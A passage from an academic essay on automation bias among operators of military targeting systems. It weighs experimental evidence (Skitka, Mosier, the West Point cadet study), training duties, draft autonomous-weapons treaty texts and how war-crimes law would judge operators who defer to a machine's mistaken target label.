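Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, extend the idea to moral blame and divide it into competence, which is the ability to recognise reasons for acting and act on them, and control over the situation, which threats or other outside interference can take away. An operator too absorbed by a display to recognise a radio reply as a reason to hold fire may lack competence at that moment, while one who has no radio, or no time to use it, lacks control over the situation.

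On this approach, failing to use an ability is different from lacking it. To decide whether a person could recognise a reason, we have to ask how they would have responded in a range of similar situations, because a single failure cannot settle the question. An operator who would have noticed the radio reply if it had been slightly louder, or had come ten seconds earlier, probably had the ability and did not use it.

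Coco reports that automation bias can be conscious or unconscious, and that pilots overtrusted automated systems even when they knew the systems could fail. Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias "weak" when people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available, and "strong" when they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. They associate weak bias with negligence. They see strong bias as a kind of deference that interferes with people's autonomy and with their duty to use their own judgement when the stakes are high.

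Strong bias is the harder of the two to excuse by this argument. An operator who heard the pilot answer had the evidence and chose to trust the computer instead. Because this operator gave up their judgement voluntarily, the remark about autonomy does not help their defence, as it might if the machine had displaced that judgement.

Weak bias fits the argument better, because nobody can weigh evidence without having looked at it. Yet not having thought of something is often a poor excuse. Hart defended punishing negligence because people who say they "just didn't think" may have been able to think, and we can fairly complain that they did not. The same goes for an operator who never glanced at the second screen. The excuse may be strongest in a case between weak and strong bias, where an operator looks straight at a contrary reading and does not take it in. That operator has made the check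 we would demand, and it is not obvious what more we could ask.

The argument is wrong to infer from the bias that operators lack the opportunity to resist it. A failing can be common, unconscious and hard to correct, yet still avoidable. Many drivers change lanes without looking over their shoulder, often without realising it, and driving instructors' warnings have limited success. We still blame a driver who hits a cyclist that way, because looking was easy.

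A defender of the argument could distinguish the pilots because virtually all of them made the error. If hardly anyone in a skilled profession catches a mistake, it is hard to say that a reasonable member of the profession would have. This is a good answer, but a limited one, because courts do not treat "reasonable" as a synonym for "usual", since a whole trade can be careless. They also consider how much effort a precaution takes, and looking at five indicators takes little. The near-unanimous result is better evidence that the cockpit or the pilots' training was defective, which shifts some of the blame without necessarily clearing the pilots.

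Lack of time is a much stronger excuse. An operator who must approve a target every few seconds has no chance to check it. The Patriot crew of 2003 had at least part of this excuse, since they had about a minute to decide and could not see the wider air picture. But this excuse does not depend on the psychology of bias. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that errors made under an unreasonable workload are not automation bias at all, because the bias involves neglecting evidence that the person had a real chance to use. If they are right, automation bias does little to explain the errors for which operators have the strongest excuse.

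Operators can also have a chance to guard against the bias before the moment of decision. Someone who knows that the display will be hard to resist can make a habit of calling the aircraft before looking at the computer's classification, much as a person who gets drowsy on long drives can plan to stop. Missing that chance can be a fault even if the later error was beyond the operator's control. But the army often fixes the order of the steps, and in those cases the army missed the chance, not the operator.

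### What an average shows about one person

Hart thought that a court dealing with negligence should ask whether a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken the precaution, and whether this defendant, with his or her own capacities, could have. Experiments mostly measure what people in general do. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions 65% of the time, but a lawyer who cites that figure to show how people behave still needs evidence about the defendant's own capacities.

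The same average can come from very different groups. Students would follow an average of about 3.9 of the six wrong instructions if every student had a 65% chance of following each one, or if 65% of them always followed the aid and the rest never did.

Skitka gives the spread of results for 39 of the students who had the aid, so we can see which description is closer. The right-hand column below shows the spread we would expect if all the students were equally prone to the error and differed only by chance.

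| Wrong instructions followed | Students | Expected if all were equally prone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 7 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 9 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 9 | 3.0 |

Some students were more prone than others to follow wrong instructions. Three times as many followed every wrong instruction as would be expected by chance if all were equally prone, and ten followed two or fewer, when between four and five would be expected. The variance in the number of wrong instructions followed was about twice what chance would produce. The average therefore describes few of the students well, and a court could not use it to estimate how likely a particular student was to resist.

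Thirty of the 39 students resisted a wrong instruction from the aid at least once. (A student who overlooked an instruction would also count as resisting it, but this was probably rare, since the students responded correctly to about 94% of the ordinary events.) On Brink and Nelkin's approach, this is good evidence that most of them had the ability to catch the aid's mistakes, since they did so during the same hour or so, on the same equipment. It is weaker evidence about any particular lapse, because a student who caught the error in the second session might have been tired by the seventh, or busy with the joystick when the wrong instruction arrived.

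The nine who followed all six are the hardest to judge. They may have been less able to divide their attention, or they may have cared less about an exercise done for course credit. Inability would tend to excuse them and indifference would not, but either could produce the same scores. Skitka found that students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong instructions, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.66. This suggests that attitude played a part, but the students answered the question afterwards, and some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

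An inquiry into a real attack could examine the particular operator and engagement instead of relying on an average. If the system keeps logs, investigators can see how often the operator checked other sources on ordinary days and whether he or she had ever overruled the machine. They can also put comparable operators through a simulation of the same engagement with the same time limit. If nearly all of them approve the attack, the operator has a reasonable claim to an excuse. If half of them stop it, the operator can still argue in mitigation that the decision was difficult. The operator's own record would matter most if it showed that he or she had caught similar errors before under similar pressure, because it would then be very hard to argue that the operator could not have caught this one.

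### Does blame make operators check?

One can defend blaming operators without deciding whether they could have avoided the error. If operators know they will have to answer for a wrongful attack, they may check more carefully, and fewer people will die.

Hart would object that this confuses the purpose of punishment with the choice of whom to punish. Preventing deaths may be a good reason to have punishments, but it does not make it fair to punish someone who could not have complied. The claim about checking still matters to the argument for excuse, because if people check more when they expect to answer for their decisions, then at least many of them could have checked all along.

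The evidence on accountability comes mainly from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), which compared students who were held accountable for their performance on a simulated flight task with students who were not. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for how quickly they responded, or how steadily they tracked the target, did not bring the same benefit. Accountability seems to have worked by directing attention, so an army that judges its operators mainly on speed should not expect this to make them more careful.

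The result was different with professionals. In the 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots in either group who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information. A sense of responsibility may protect people from the bias, as this finding is sometimes taken to show, but the researchers made the comparison after the experiment, and conscientious pilots could both feel more accountable and check more without either causing the other.

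Perhaps the pilots did not respond because they already felt answerable. Airline pilots can lose their licences, and on real flights their own lives depend on their decisions, so an experimenter's instruction would add little. Students in a laboratory start with almost nothing at stake. If so, weapon operators are probably more like the pilots, and the threat of blame would change their behaviour less than the student experiment suggests.

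Few researchers have followed up the question, as Wilkins notes in a thesis on accountability and automation. Shah and Bliss came closest to the military case in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), in which 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Wilkins counts their experiment among those in which accountability improved performance. But Kupfer's participants did not check the AI's recommendations more thoroughly when the researchers emphasised that they were responsible for the decision. Two positive results with students and two null results, one with pilots and one with people selecting job applicants, are weak evidence for a policy of punishment.

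Whom people answer to also matters. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often leads to more effort and better decisions, but that anticipating what someone else wants can make decisions worse. An operator who answers to a commander impatient for targets may approve more of them, while one who answers to an independent reviewer would have a reason to look for contrary evidence.

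Blame after a disaster also differs from accountability in an experiment. The students knew beforehand that they would have to account for what they did, whatever the outcome. A weapon operator may approve hundreds of correct targets before a wrong one, and then face an inquiry months later that may punish nobody, as happened after the loss of Flight 655. Such a remote prospect is unlikely to change what the operator does on an ordinary shift. Regular review of a sample of decisions, including correct ones, would be closer to what Skitka's group tested. It would also reveal which operators never check, before one of them approves a wrong target.

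Armies have other ways to get operators to check an AI's advice. In Kupfer's experiment, telling people about the AI's possible errors worked, though stressing their responsibility did not. In another study that Romeo and Conti review, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had people wait for the AI's advice, ask for it, or commit to an answer before seeing it. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when the AI simply explained its advice. But some people who decide first then cling to their own answer when the AI is right, as Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found with medical diagnoses. Buçinca's participants also liked and trusted the more demanding designs less, so operators may not ask for them even if the designs would reduce their mistakes.

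## The West Point experiment and the higher standard for trained operators

Psychologists have rarely tested soldiers for automation bias. Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, and found that the cadets followed an AI's wrong advice about half as often as civilians of a similar age. If military training produced that difference, the finding would support holding trained operators to a higher standard than other people.

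### Telling friend from enemy in ten seconds

In May 2025, 236 cadets from a compulsory international relations course completed the survey for a little course credit. They looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to judge whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. Ten timed rounds followed, with 10 or 7 seconds per image and some of the features obscured. The last five were harder, and in some images one feature was completely invisible.

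After the cadet answered, a recommendation usually appeared, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested on the task or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. The cadet could then keep the first answer or change it.

The civilians came from an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. For a fair comparison, Kahn and colleagues used only the 702 who had been to university and were 25 or younger. To measure automation bias, they looked at the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could find the right answer in the picture.

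| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the rounds counted, including those in which the AI was right. The AI was wrong about half the time, so the chance of following it when it was wrong is about twice as high. Kahn and colleagues estimate that chance at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, using the 870 wrong-advice rounds with full data. These figures are adjusted for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although the cadets' figure rests on only about 20 errors.

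Even the adjusted figures include rounds in which the person had already given the wrong answer and the AI agreed. The rounds in which the person was right and the AI contradicted them are more telling. If first answers were as accurate as those during practice, the cadets faced roughly 200 such rounds and the civilians 410. The cadets switched to the AI's answer in about one in ten of these rounds, and the civilians in about one in three.

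The civilians may have been less suggestible than this makes them look, because their practice scores were hardly better than chance. Many of their correct answers must have been guesses, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Some of them relied on the AI no more than a rational person who knew as little would have. The adjustment for practice scores should correct for part of this, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the cadets may still have resisted the AI partly because they were better at recognising aircraft.

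The figures for rejecting correct advice are less informative. Kahn and colleagues report them as algorithm aversion and conclude that the cadets were as prone to it as the civilians. They counted people as following the AI only if they switched to its answer. They write that they looked at advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals suggest that they counted every easier round with AI advice. (An AI gave the advice in four of the nine versions of a round, so 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each would produce about 524 such rounds, close to the 516 counted.) If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI give the same answer and kept it was counted as rejecting good advice. The 45% figure is therefore poor evidence of algorithm aversion in either group.

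Cadets and civilians both changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so it is unclear whether the errors had much to do with machines. The experiment may have measured how readily people defer to advice of any kind. That tendency would also apply to the air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes, who trusted his colleagues' reports.

### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point or civilian life. The academy selects its cadets, who expect to use such systems in combat and so have a reason to take the task seriously. The cadets were also all at an American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries.

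The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became part of ordinary life in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology. That is fair about the task itself, but it does not show that people in 2025 trusted an AI's advice as much as people in 2022 did.

The experiment was also very different from combat. It took a median of 12 minutes, nobody was in danger, and there were no long quiet watches in which to become complacent. It measured only commission errors, not whether cadets would notice a danger that the software had failed to flag. Most of the people at the consoles of a real air-defence battery are not future officers from a selective academy, and Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers.

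Some results fit the idea that the cadets had learned to judge AI sensibly. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas that description made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets were also more enthusiastic than the civilians about the uses of AI, more worried about its dangers, and less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

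The cadets also knew more about AI, but this may not be what protected them. After the researchers controlled for group, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. So if West Point made the difference, it may have done so by teaching cadets to be careful under pressure rather than through anything specific to AI.

Another possibility is that knowledge of AI helps only after a certain point. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the paper on the original nine-country experiment, reports that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little experience were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those with the most experience. The pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well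 they understand it. The West Point study's model assumes a steady rise or fall, so it could miss such a pattern.

The upper end of the curve is uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the questions testing their knowledge of AI correctly. The lower end matters more for assigning blame. If it is right, a short introduction to AI could turn recruits who distrust the machine into operators who trust it too much. An army that later cited this introduction as proof that an operator "had the training" would be citing something that may have contributed to the error.

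### The case for blaming trained operators more

Two hypothetical operators each fire on a friendly aircraft because the screen shows "hostile". Neither radios the aircraft first, although both have time. One has learned about automation bias, has practised calling aircraft before firing, and applied for the post knowing that this was part of the job. The other is a clerk whom a commander put at the console that morning because someone was ill. Most of us would blame the trained operator more.

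One reason for the higher standard is that the trained operator knew the machine might be wrong and that they might be inclined to believe it anyway, while the clerk can truthfully say that neither possibility occurred to them.

The trained operator also had a means of countering the bias, so the complaint that people under its influence have no fair opportunity to avoid the error does not apply. Knowledge alone would not be enough, because someone who knows about the bias but has no radio, second display or time is in much the same position as the clerk, and possibly a more distressing one.

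An operator's role also affects how much they are to blame. A lifeguard who misses a drowning swimmer while looking at his phone is more to blame than a sunbather who does the same, because the lifeguard took on the job of watching and other people relied on that. Parents let their children swim further out when there is a lifeguard. Similarly, commanders may let a fallible system select targets only because they expect an operator to catch its mistakes. An operator who approves every target without checking removes the safeguard that made using the system seem acceptable.

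This last point assumes that the operator took the job freely. A conscript posted to a targeting unit did not volunteer for a demanding standard and may face punishment for refusing the post. Conscripts still have duties to the people they might kill, so the point applies to them too, but less strongly than to a professional who sought the job.

An operator who avoids training is at fault for avoiding it, so holding trained operators to a higher standard does not reward ignorance. Someone who skips the course because they would rather not know how the system fails cannot use that ignorance as an excuse. If the army never offered a course, the operator is less to blame and the army is more to blame.

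The West Point results support this argument a little. If trained people follow wrong advice half as often as others, an error by a trained person is less typical, and we can infer more from it about how that person behaved. But the cadets still followed some wrong advice, even though the pictures were easy, they were in no danger, and they had practised only minutes before. An error by a trained operator is therefore weak evidence of carelessness until we know what the operator did.

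### Being prone to a bias and knowing that it is at work

Philosophers have had a similar debate about whether people are to blame for implicit bias, which consists of attitudes towards social groups that affect people's judgement unintentionally and often without their noticing. A member of a hiring committee may sincerely believe in equality and still give a lower mark to a CV with a woman's name on it. One argument against blaming people for this is that the bias works outside their awareness and control.

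Holroyd (2012), in *Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, argues that this does not follow. People may be unable to switch off a bias at the moment of judgement, but they can take steps beforehand that limit its influence, and we often hold people responsible for things they control only indirectly. Washington and Kelly (2016), in *Who's Responsible for This?*, argue that blame also depends on what people ought to have known. Someone who judged CVs before psychologists had documented implicit bias had a better excuse than someone who makes the same biased judgements today, when the findings are easy to find. The excuse is weaker still for people whose job is to evaluate others.

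Both arguments apply to weapon operators, perhaps even those without formal training. A person whose job is to approve a machine's targets could be expected to learn that people tend to approve too many.

But people who know they are prone to a bias may still not know when it is affecting them. Suppose an operator knows that about 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that operators miss most of those. This gives the operator no reason to suspect any particular recommendation more than the others, and accepting a wrong one feels just like accepting a right one. The hiring committee member has the same difficulty with each CV.

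General knowledge of the bias is therefore mainly a reason to adopt a routine, such as calling every aircraft before firing, and to keep to it even when the answer seems obvious. It counts against an operator in some situations and not in others:

- An operator who skips the call to save effort is more to blame than an untrained person, because they knew what the call was for.
- An operator who makes the call, listens, and honestly mishears the reply because the screen has primed them to expect silence has done what the knowledge required. Their training is no reason to blame them more.
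- An operator who hears a clear reply and dismisses it as a trick has a specific sign that something is wrong. They also know that people in their position tend to explain such signs away, which should have made them take it more seriously. Here the training counts heavily against them.

Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and whether a general awareness of automation bias can ever meet that requirement is a further question of criminal law.

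Operators are easier to blame than members of a hiring committee when a check was available, because an operator can often verify a single judgement, for example by seeing whether an aircraft answers the radio. A committee member usually cannot, because there is no simple fact about how good a candidate is. But operators are harder to blame in another respect, because they rarely control the pace of the work or the design of the display, whereas committee members can usually slow down or agree to remove the names from the CVs.

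### What the training has to contain

If trained operators are to blame mainly for skipping a routine, their training justifies a higher standard only if it taught them a routine that works. A lecture on automation bias does not teach one, and neither does an order to "always verify", which on its own did little to help the students in Skitka's experiment.

Operators need to know how their particular system fails and which signs reveal the failure. West Point teaches cadets the principles of working with AI, and its academic theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". This may have taught them a general caution that they carried over to an unfamiliar task. But general caution would be poor preparation for a system like Patriot, whose operators needed to know that a friendly aircraft descending towards its base could look like an anti-radiation missile.

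Operators also need practice at catching errors they have not been told to expect, after long runs of correct answers and at the speed of real operations. If everyone knows that the next recommendation will be wrong, an exercise tests only whether people can use the second display, not whether they will think to look at it. An army that recorded the results of unannounced tests would also know whether the course had done enough to justify a higher standard.

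The routine also has to fit the job. Suppose instructors teach a check that takes 40 seconds, and a commander then expects a decision every 20. Operators can only keep to the commander's schedule by skipping the check, so the army can cite the training as evidence of good intentions, but the operators have no usable safeguard. The same is true if operators have to give a long justification for refusing a recommendation but not for approving one.

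Finally, the training has to be recent enough to still have some effect. Lai and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences: II*, tested nine brief exercises that immediately reduced implicit preferences, and found that none still worked after a delay of several hours to several days. Rehearsed skills may last longer than attitudes shifted by a short exercise, but an inquiry should be wary of a certificate that is several years old.

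### What states have promised

Operators cannot give themselves this training, so much depends on what armies are obliged to provide. At present the international commitments are weak.

The non-binding 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* covers people who accept or reject targets recommended by software, because they approve the use of military AI. Under the declaration, their training should let them "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" of a system, make sound judgements about using it and mitigate the risk of automation bias. But the provision does not explain how training should achieve this or mention practice in catching errors.

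A United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has been drafting more detailed provisions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The 18 December version of the group's *Rolling text* (2025) proposes that states train operators and the chain of command in what a weapon can and cannot do, provide understandable interfaces, and take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

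Kahn and colleagues note that the May 2025 draft called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias. The later wording usefully adds "prevent" but unfortunately drops "detect". An army that has never checked whether its operators over-rely on a system will struggle to show, after a wrongful attack, that a competent operator would have behaved differently.

The December draft is also firmer about holding individuals to account than about preparing them. States "must" ensure individual accountability for the use of these weapons, in line with their existing legal obligations, but they "should" provide training and understandable interfaces. Diplomats may have kept "must" for what the law already requires. Even so, a state could follow the mandatory parts by punishing an operator it had never trained to resist automation bias.

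The draft says states should take the measures on training and automation bias "in addition to their legal obligations". The campaign Stop Killer Robots asked for those words to be deleted in *Box IV* (2026), its March statement to the group, because it wants the measures to be binding.

The draft is also limited to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit that description, but software that only recommends targets for a person to approve does not, even though its users are exposed to the same bias.

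The group revised the text again in 2026. Near the end of its last session, in early September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, Armenia's delegate welcomed the safeguards on bias in a draft that the chair circulated on 3 September. The chair also said he had dropped one disputed paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. The group adopted its final report by consensus that week. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that the references to human judgement and control created no new legal standards.

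When the convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented them from opening negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The members instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

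No treaty specifically requires armies to train operators against automation bias, and none is likely to before 2028. Weaker commitments can still affect who is blamed for an error. A state that has endorsed the 2023 declaration has accepted that the bias is foreseeable and that training against it is the state's job. If it skips the training and an operator then defers to a wrong recommendation, it cannot reasonably blame the operator alone.

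## An operator who approves the wrong target, judged under the law of war crimes

An operator can be badly at fault for a mistaken attack without committing a war crime. The main targeting crimes cover people who mean to attack civilians or know they are doing so, and an operator who believed a machine's mistake did neither. Some courts and legal systems accept lower standards of fault, under which an operator who had doubts may be guilty. Automation bias matters here mainly because it stops operators from having the doubts that could make them guilty under those standards.

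Coco tests the standards on the drone described earlier, whose software mistakes a civilian car for an enemy military vehicle. A few invented details make the results easier to compare. Suppose the car is a van carrying a family, with luggage strapped to the roof. The operator has 40 seconds to decide and a second screen showing the drone's video. In the basic version, the operator reads "military vehicle" on the main screen, believes it, and approves the attack without looking at the video.

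### Intent and knowledge

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people under a treaty called the Rome Statute. Article 30 of the Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists.

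The operator meant to have the van destroyed, so the conduct was intentional. But the van's civilian status is a circumstance that the attacker must know about, and the operator did not. The crime of attacking civilians also requires that the attacker intended civilians to be the object of the attack. Coco concludes that the machine's error would usually rule out both the knowledge and the intent. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes the same problem as a "responsibility gap", in which a human relies on an algorithm and there may be nobody with the required state of mind.

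Even an operator with serious doubts would probably escape conviction. In 2009, in the case of Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, ICC judges held that a person must be close to certain that a consequence will follow. They excluded *dolus eventualis*, a standard in some civil-law countries that covers people who foresee a harmful result, do not want it, and go ahead anyway. The court took the same view in the case of another militia leader, Germain Katanga, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). An operator who saw the luggage, thought there was a 40% chance that the van was civilian and approved the attack would fall well short of that near-certainty. However, Bo (2022) notes in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that opinions still differ on whether the Statute leaves room for *dolus eventualis*.

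ICC judges have been more flexible about evidence. In Katanga's case and a later one against Bosco Ntaganda, they accepted that an attack's indiscriminate nature can help prove intent to attack civilians. A prosecutor might try this argument against an operator who approved hundreds of targets without looking at any of them. But Coco points out that the defendant must at least have been aware of civilians in the targeted area. An operator who believed the software's labels could reply that they thought they were hitting only military vehicles.

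The legal scholar McFarland has proposed treating wilful blindness as knowledge, which would also extend the Statute. Wilfully blind people realise that something is very probably true and avoid confirming it so that they can deny having known. An operator who suspects that the van is civilian and switches off the video for that reason would be wilfully blind. Most operators with automation bias would not be, because they leave the video unwatched out of confidence in the machine. Coco adds that no ICC ruling has endorsed the proposal, and that even a wilfully blind operator might lack the intent to make civilians the object of the attack.

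### Excessive harm to bystanders

Suppose instead that the vehicle is military, but the software has failed to detect a crowd at a bus stop beside it. The vehicle is then a lawful target, so the relevant crime is launching an attack knowing that it will cause incidental harm to civilians, civilian property or the environment that is "clearly excessive" compared with the expected military advantage.

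Prosecutors at the ICC do not normally have to prove that the accused personally made the value judgement contained in the definition of a crime. A guard who knows how he is treating his prisoners, for example, can be guilty of inhumane treatment even if he never thought of it as inhumane. Excessive harm is an exception. Under a footnote in the court's *Elements of Crimes*, which sets out what prosecutors must prove, the attacker must actually have judged that the harm would be excessive.

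Coco thinks this footnote will protect most operators with automation bias. An operator who saw an empty street on the display had no harm to judge. On this reading, one who saw a crowd but assumed the system had already accounted for it would also be protected. This result is strange because it favours operators who leave the judgement to a machine over those who make it themselves.

### Why even an unreasonable mistake clears the operator

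Under Article 32 of the Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime. This adds little to Article 30, which already requires the prosecutor to prove that the operator knew the van was civilian. An operator who believed the van was military lacked that knowledge, even if the belief was unreasonable.

Heller (2023) gives the example of a soldier who kills a small child because he mistakes the child's stuffed animal for a grenade. If the soldier honestly believed it was a grenade, no court could convict him of a war crime that requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, even if his belief was grossly negligent.

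The operator's mistaken belief must be honest, and the more unreasonable it looks, the more likely a court is to conclude that the operator is lying. The mistake must also concern something that matters to the crime. An operator who means to kill one civilian and hits another by mistake still intended to attack a civilian.

Research on automation bias may help an operator prove that they honestly believed the machine. A judge might find it hard to believe that anyone could approve the attack in good faith with a family's luggage in plain view on the second screen, but the experiments on pilots and students show that people do accept a machine's answer even when evidence against it is easily available. Under Article 30, the bias makes the operator's claim more credible rather than excusing a crime, because an operator who did believe the machine committed no crime. The operator may still deserve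 moral blame for not looking.

### Recklessness and negligence

The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a broader standard when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians during the siege of Sarajevo. The judges drew on Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully". In its commentary on the treaty, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts recklessness as wilful and describes a reckless person as someone who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening".

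Under this standard, the operator who thought there was a 40% chance that the van was civilian would probably be guilty, but the one who never doubted the software would not, because nobody can accept a possibility that has not occurred to them. One passage of the Galić trial judgment may go further, since it requires only that the accused was aware, or "should have been aware", that the victims were civilians. The quoted phrase sounds like negligence, although the judges said that mere negligence was not enough. A court that took it literally could convict an operator whose mistake was honest but unreasonable.

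Negligence requires no awareness of the risk. In English law, people are negligent if they take an unjustifiable risk and so fall below the standard of a reasonable person in the circumstances. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for American states, makes negligence harder to prove. The risk must be substantial, and failing to notice it must be a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take. Coco uses both definitions to show what conduct a country could punish if it made negligence enough for a war crime.

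If the luggage was visible for the full 40 seconds and the operator only had to turn their head, not looking might be a gross deviation. If it was visible for three seconds in a grainy picture while the operator was answering a message from headquarters, missing it might still fall below the English standard, but it would hardly be a gross deviation.

Automation bias is not in itself a defence to negligence, because courts compare the operator with a reasonable person. But it affects what they can expect of that person. If nearly every competent operator approved the same attack in a simulation, a prosecutor would struggle to prove a gross deviation from reasonable conduct.

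### When the operator does nothing

The law is less certain if the operator is on the loop and simply lets the drone attack. Bo points out that the Rome Statute refers to "directing" or "launching" an attack, which are both actions, and that failing to verify a target or suspend an attack is not a crime in its own right.

Most national legal systems treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Additional Protocol I obliges states to suppress grave breaches that result from such failures. But the drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about whether the Statute covers them anyway.

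Bo finds a suitable duty in the law of armed conflict, which requires those carrying out an attack to suspend it if they expect it to be unlawful. But an operator who only monitors a drone may not count as carrying out its attack. A prosecutor could instead treat switching on the drone as the criminal act, but intent would be even harder to prove because the operator did not yet know about the van.

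The operator must also have been able to stop the attack. This requirement would clear someone whose radio link had failed or who had only two seconds. Automation bias is a harder case. Wood and Rebera argue that it can leave a person psychologically unable to intervene, but a court would probably still find that an operator with a working abort button and enough time was able to use it. Bo discusses omissions at length in *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023). She wants a treaty that gives individual operators duties to act and ensures they can fulfil them. According to the Asser Institute's *Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and international criminal law*, she thinks it would be fair under those conditions to hold operators criminally responsible for failing to stop an unlawful attack.

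Until the law is clearer, an operator who approves a strike on a wrongly labelled target may be easier to convict than one who believes the same label and lets the strike go ahead without intervening.

### An operator who was warned and saw the luggage

Suppose instructors had warned the operator that the software confuses loaded vans with military trucks. This time the operator looks at the video, sees the luggage, thinks the target could be one of those vans, and approves the attack anyway for fear of losing it.

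This operator is reckless. The operator had learned in training that the luggage was a sign of a particular error, noticed the luggage, and still approved the attack. Without that warning, the luggage might have meant nothing to the operator, and approving the attack might have been a blameless mistake.

The operator would still probably not be guilty under Article 30, because suspecting that the van is civilian is different from being nearly certain of it. Heller writes that an operator "could hardly plead ignorance" after continuing to use a weapon that had already behaved unpredictably. That argument is persuasive as proof of recklessness, but Heller acknowledges that the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and that recklessness is sometimes enough under customary international law, the rules that states follow as binding even without a treaty. The verdict could therefore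 depend on which court hears the case.

This table compares the warned operator with two operators who never look at the video. The comparison applies only if the court has jurisdiction over a crime that uses the standard in question.

| Standard | Not warned, never looks | Warned, never looks | Warned, sees the luggage and has doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge (Article 30) | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
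| Recklessness | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless they knew the risk of skipping the check | Guilty |
| Negligence (English law) | Guilty if a reasonable operator would have looked | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Negligence (Model Penal Code) | Guilty only if not looking was a gross deviation | More likely to be guilty | Guilty |

An operator is not reckless if the danger never crosses their mind, even if their training warned them of it. Someone who has forgotten the warning may be negligent, because a reasonable person with that training would have checked. An operator who remembers the warning, sees the luggage and honestly concludes that it is military supplies is not reckless either, provided they no longer think the van might be civilian.

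The case is harder when the operator has only a general warning that the software sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the operator knows that 2% of the software's targets are wrong and approves 500 of them without checking. About ten will be wrong, and if the errors are independent, the chance that none will be is about 1 in 24,000. The operator can be practically certain of attacking a wrong target at some point. But a criminal charge normally concerns a particular attack, and the operator had reason to think that each one was 98% likely to be lawful.

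A 2% risk may be justified if the target is important and the operator has no way to check it, but it is much harder to justify if a glance at the second screen would have removed most of the risk. General knowledge of the machine's errors, or of automation bias, can therefore support a finding of recklessness against an operator who knew there was an easy check and deliberately skipped it, but it is not enough against one who checked and missed the luggage.

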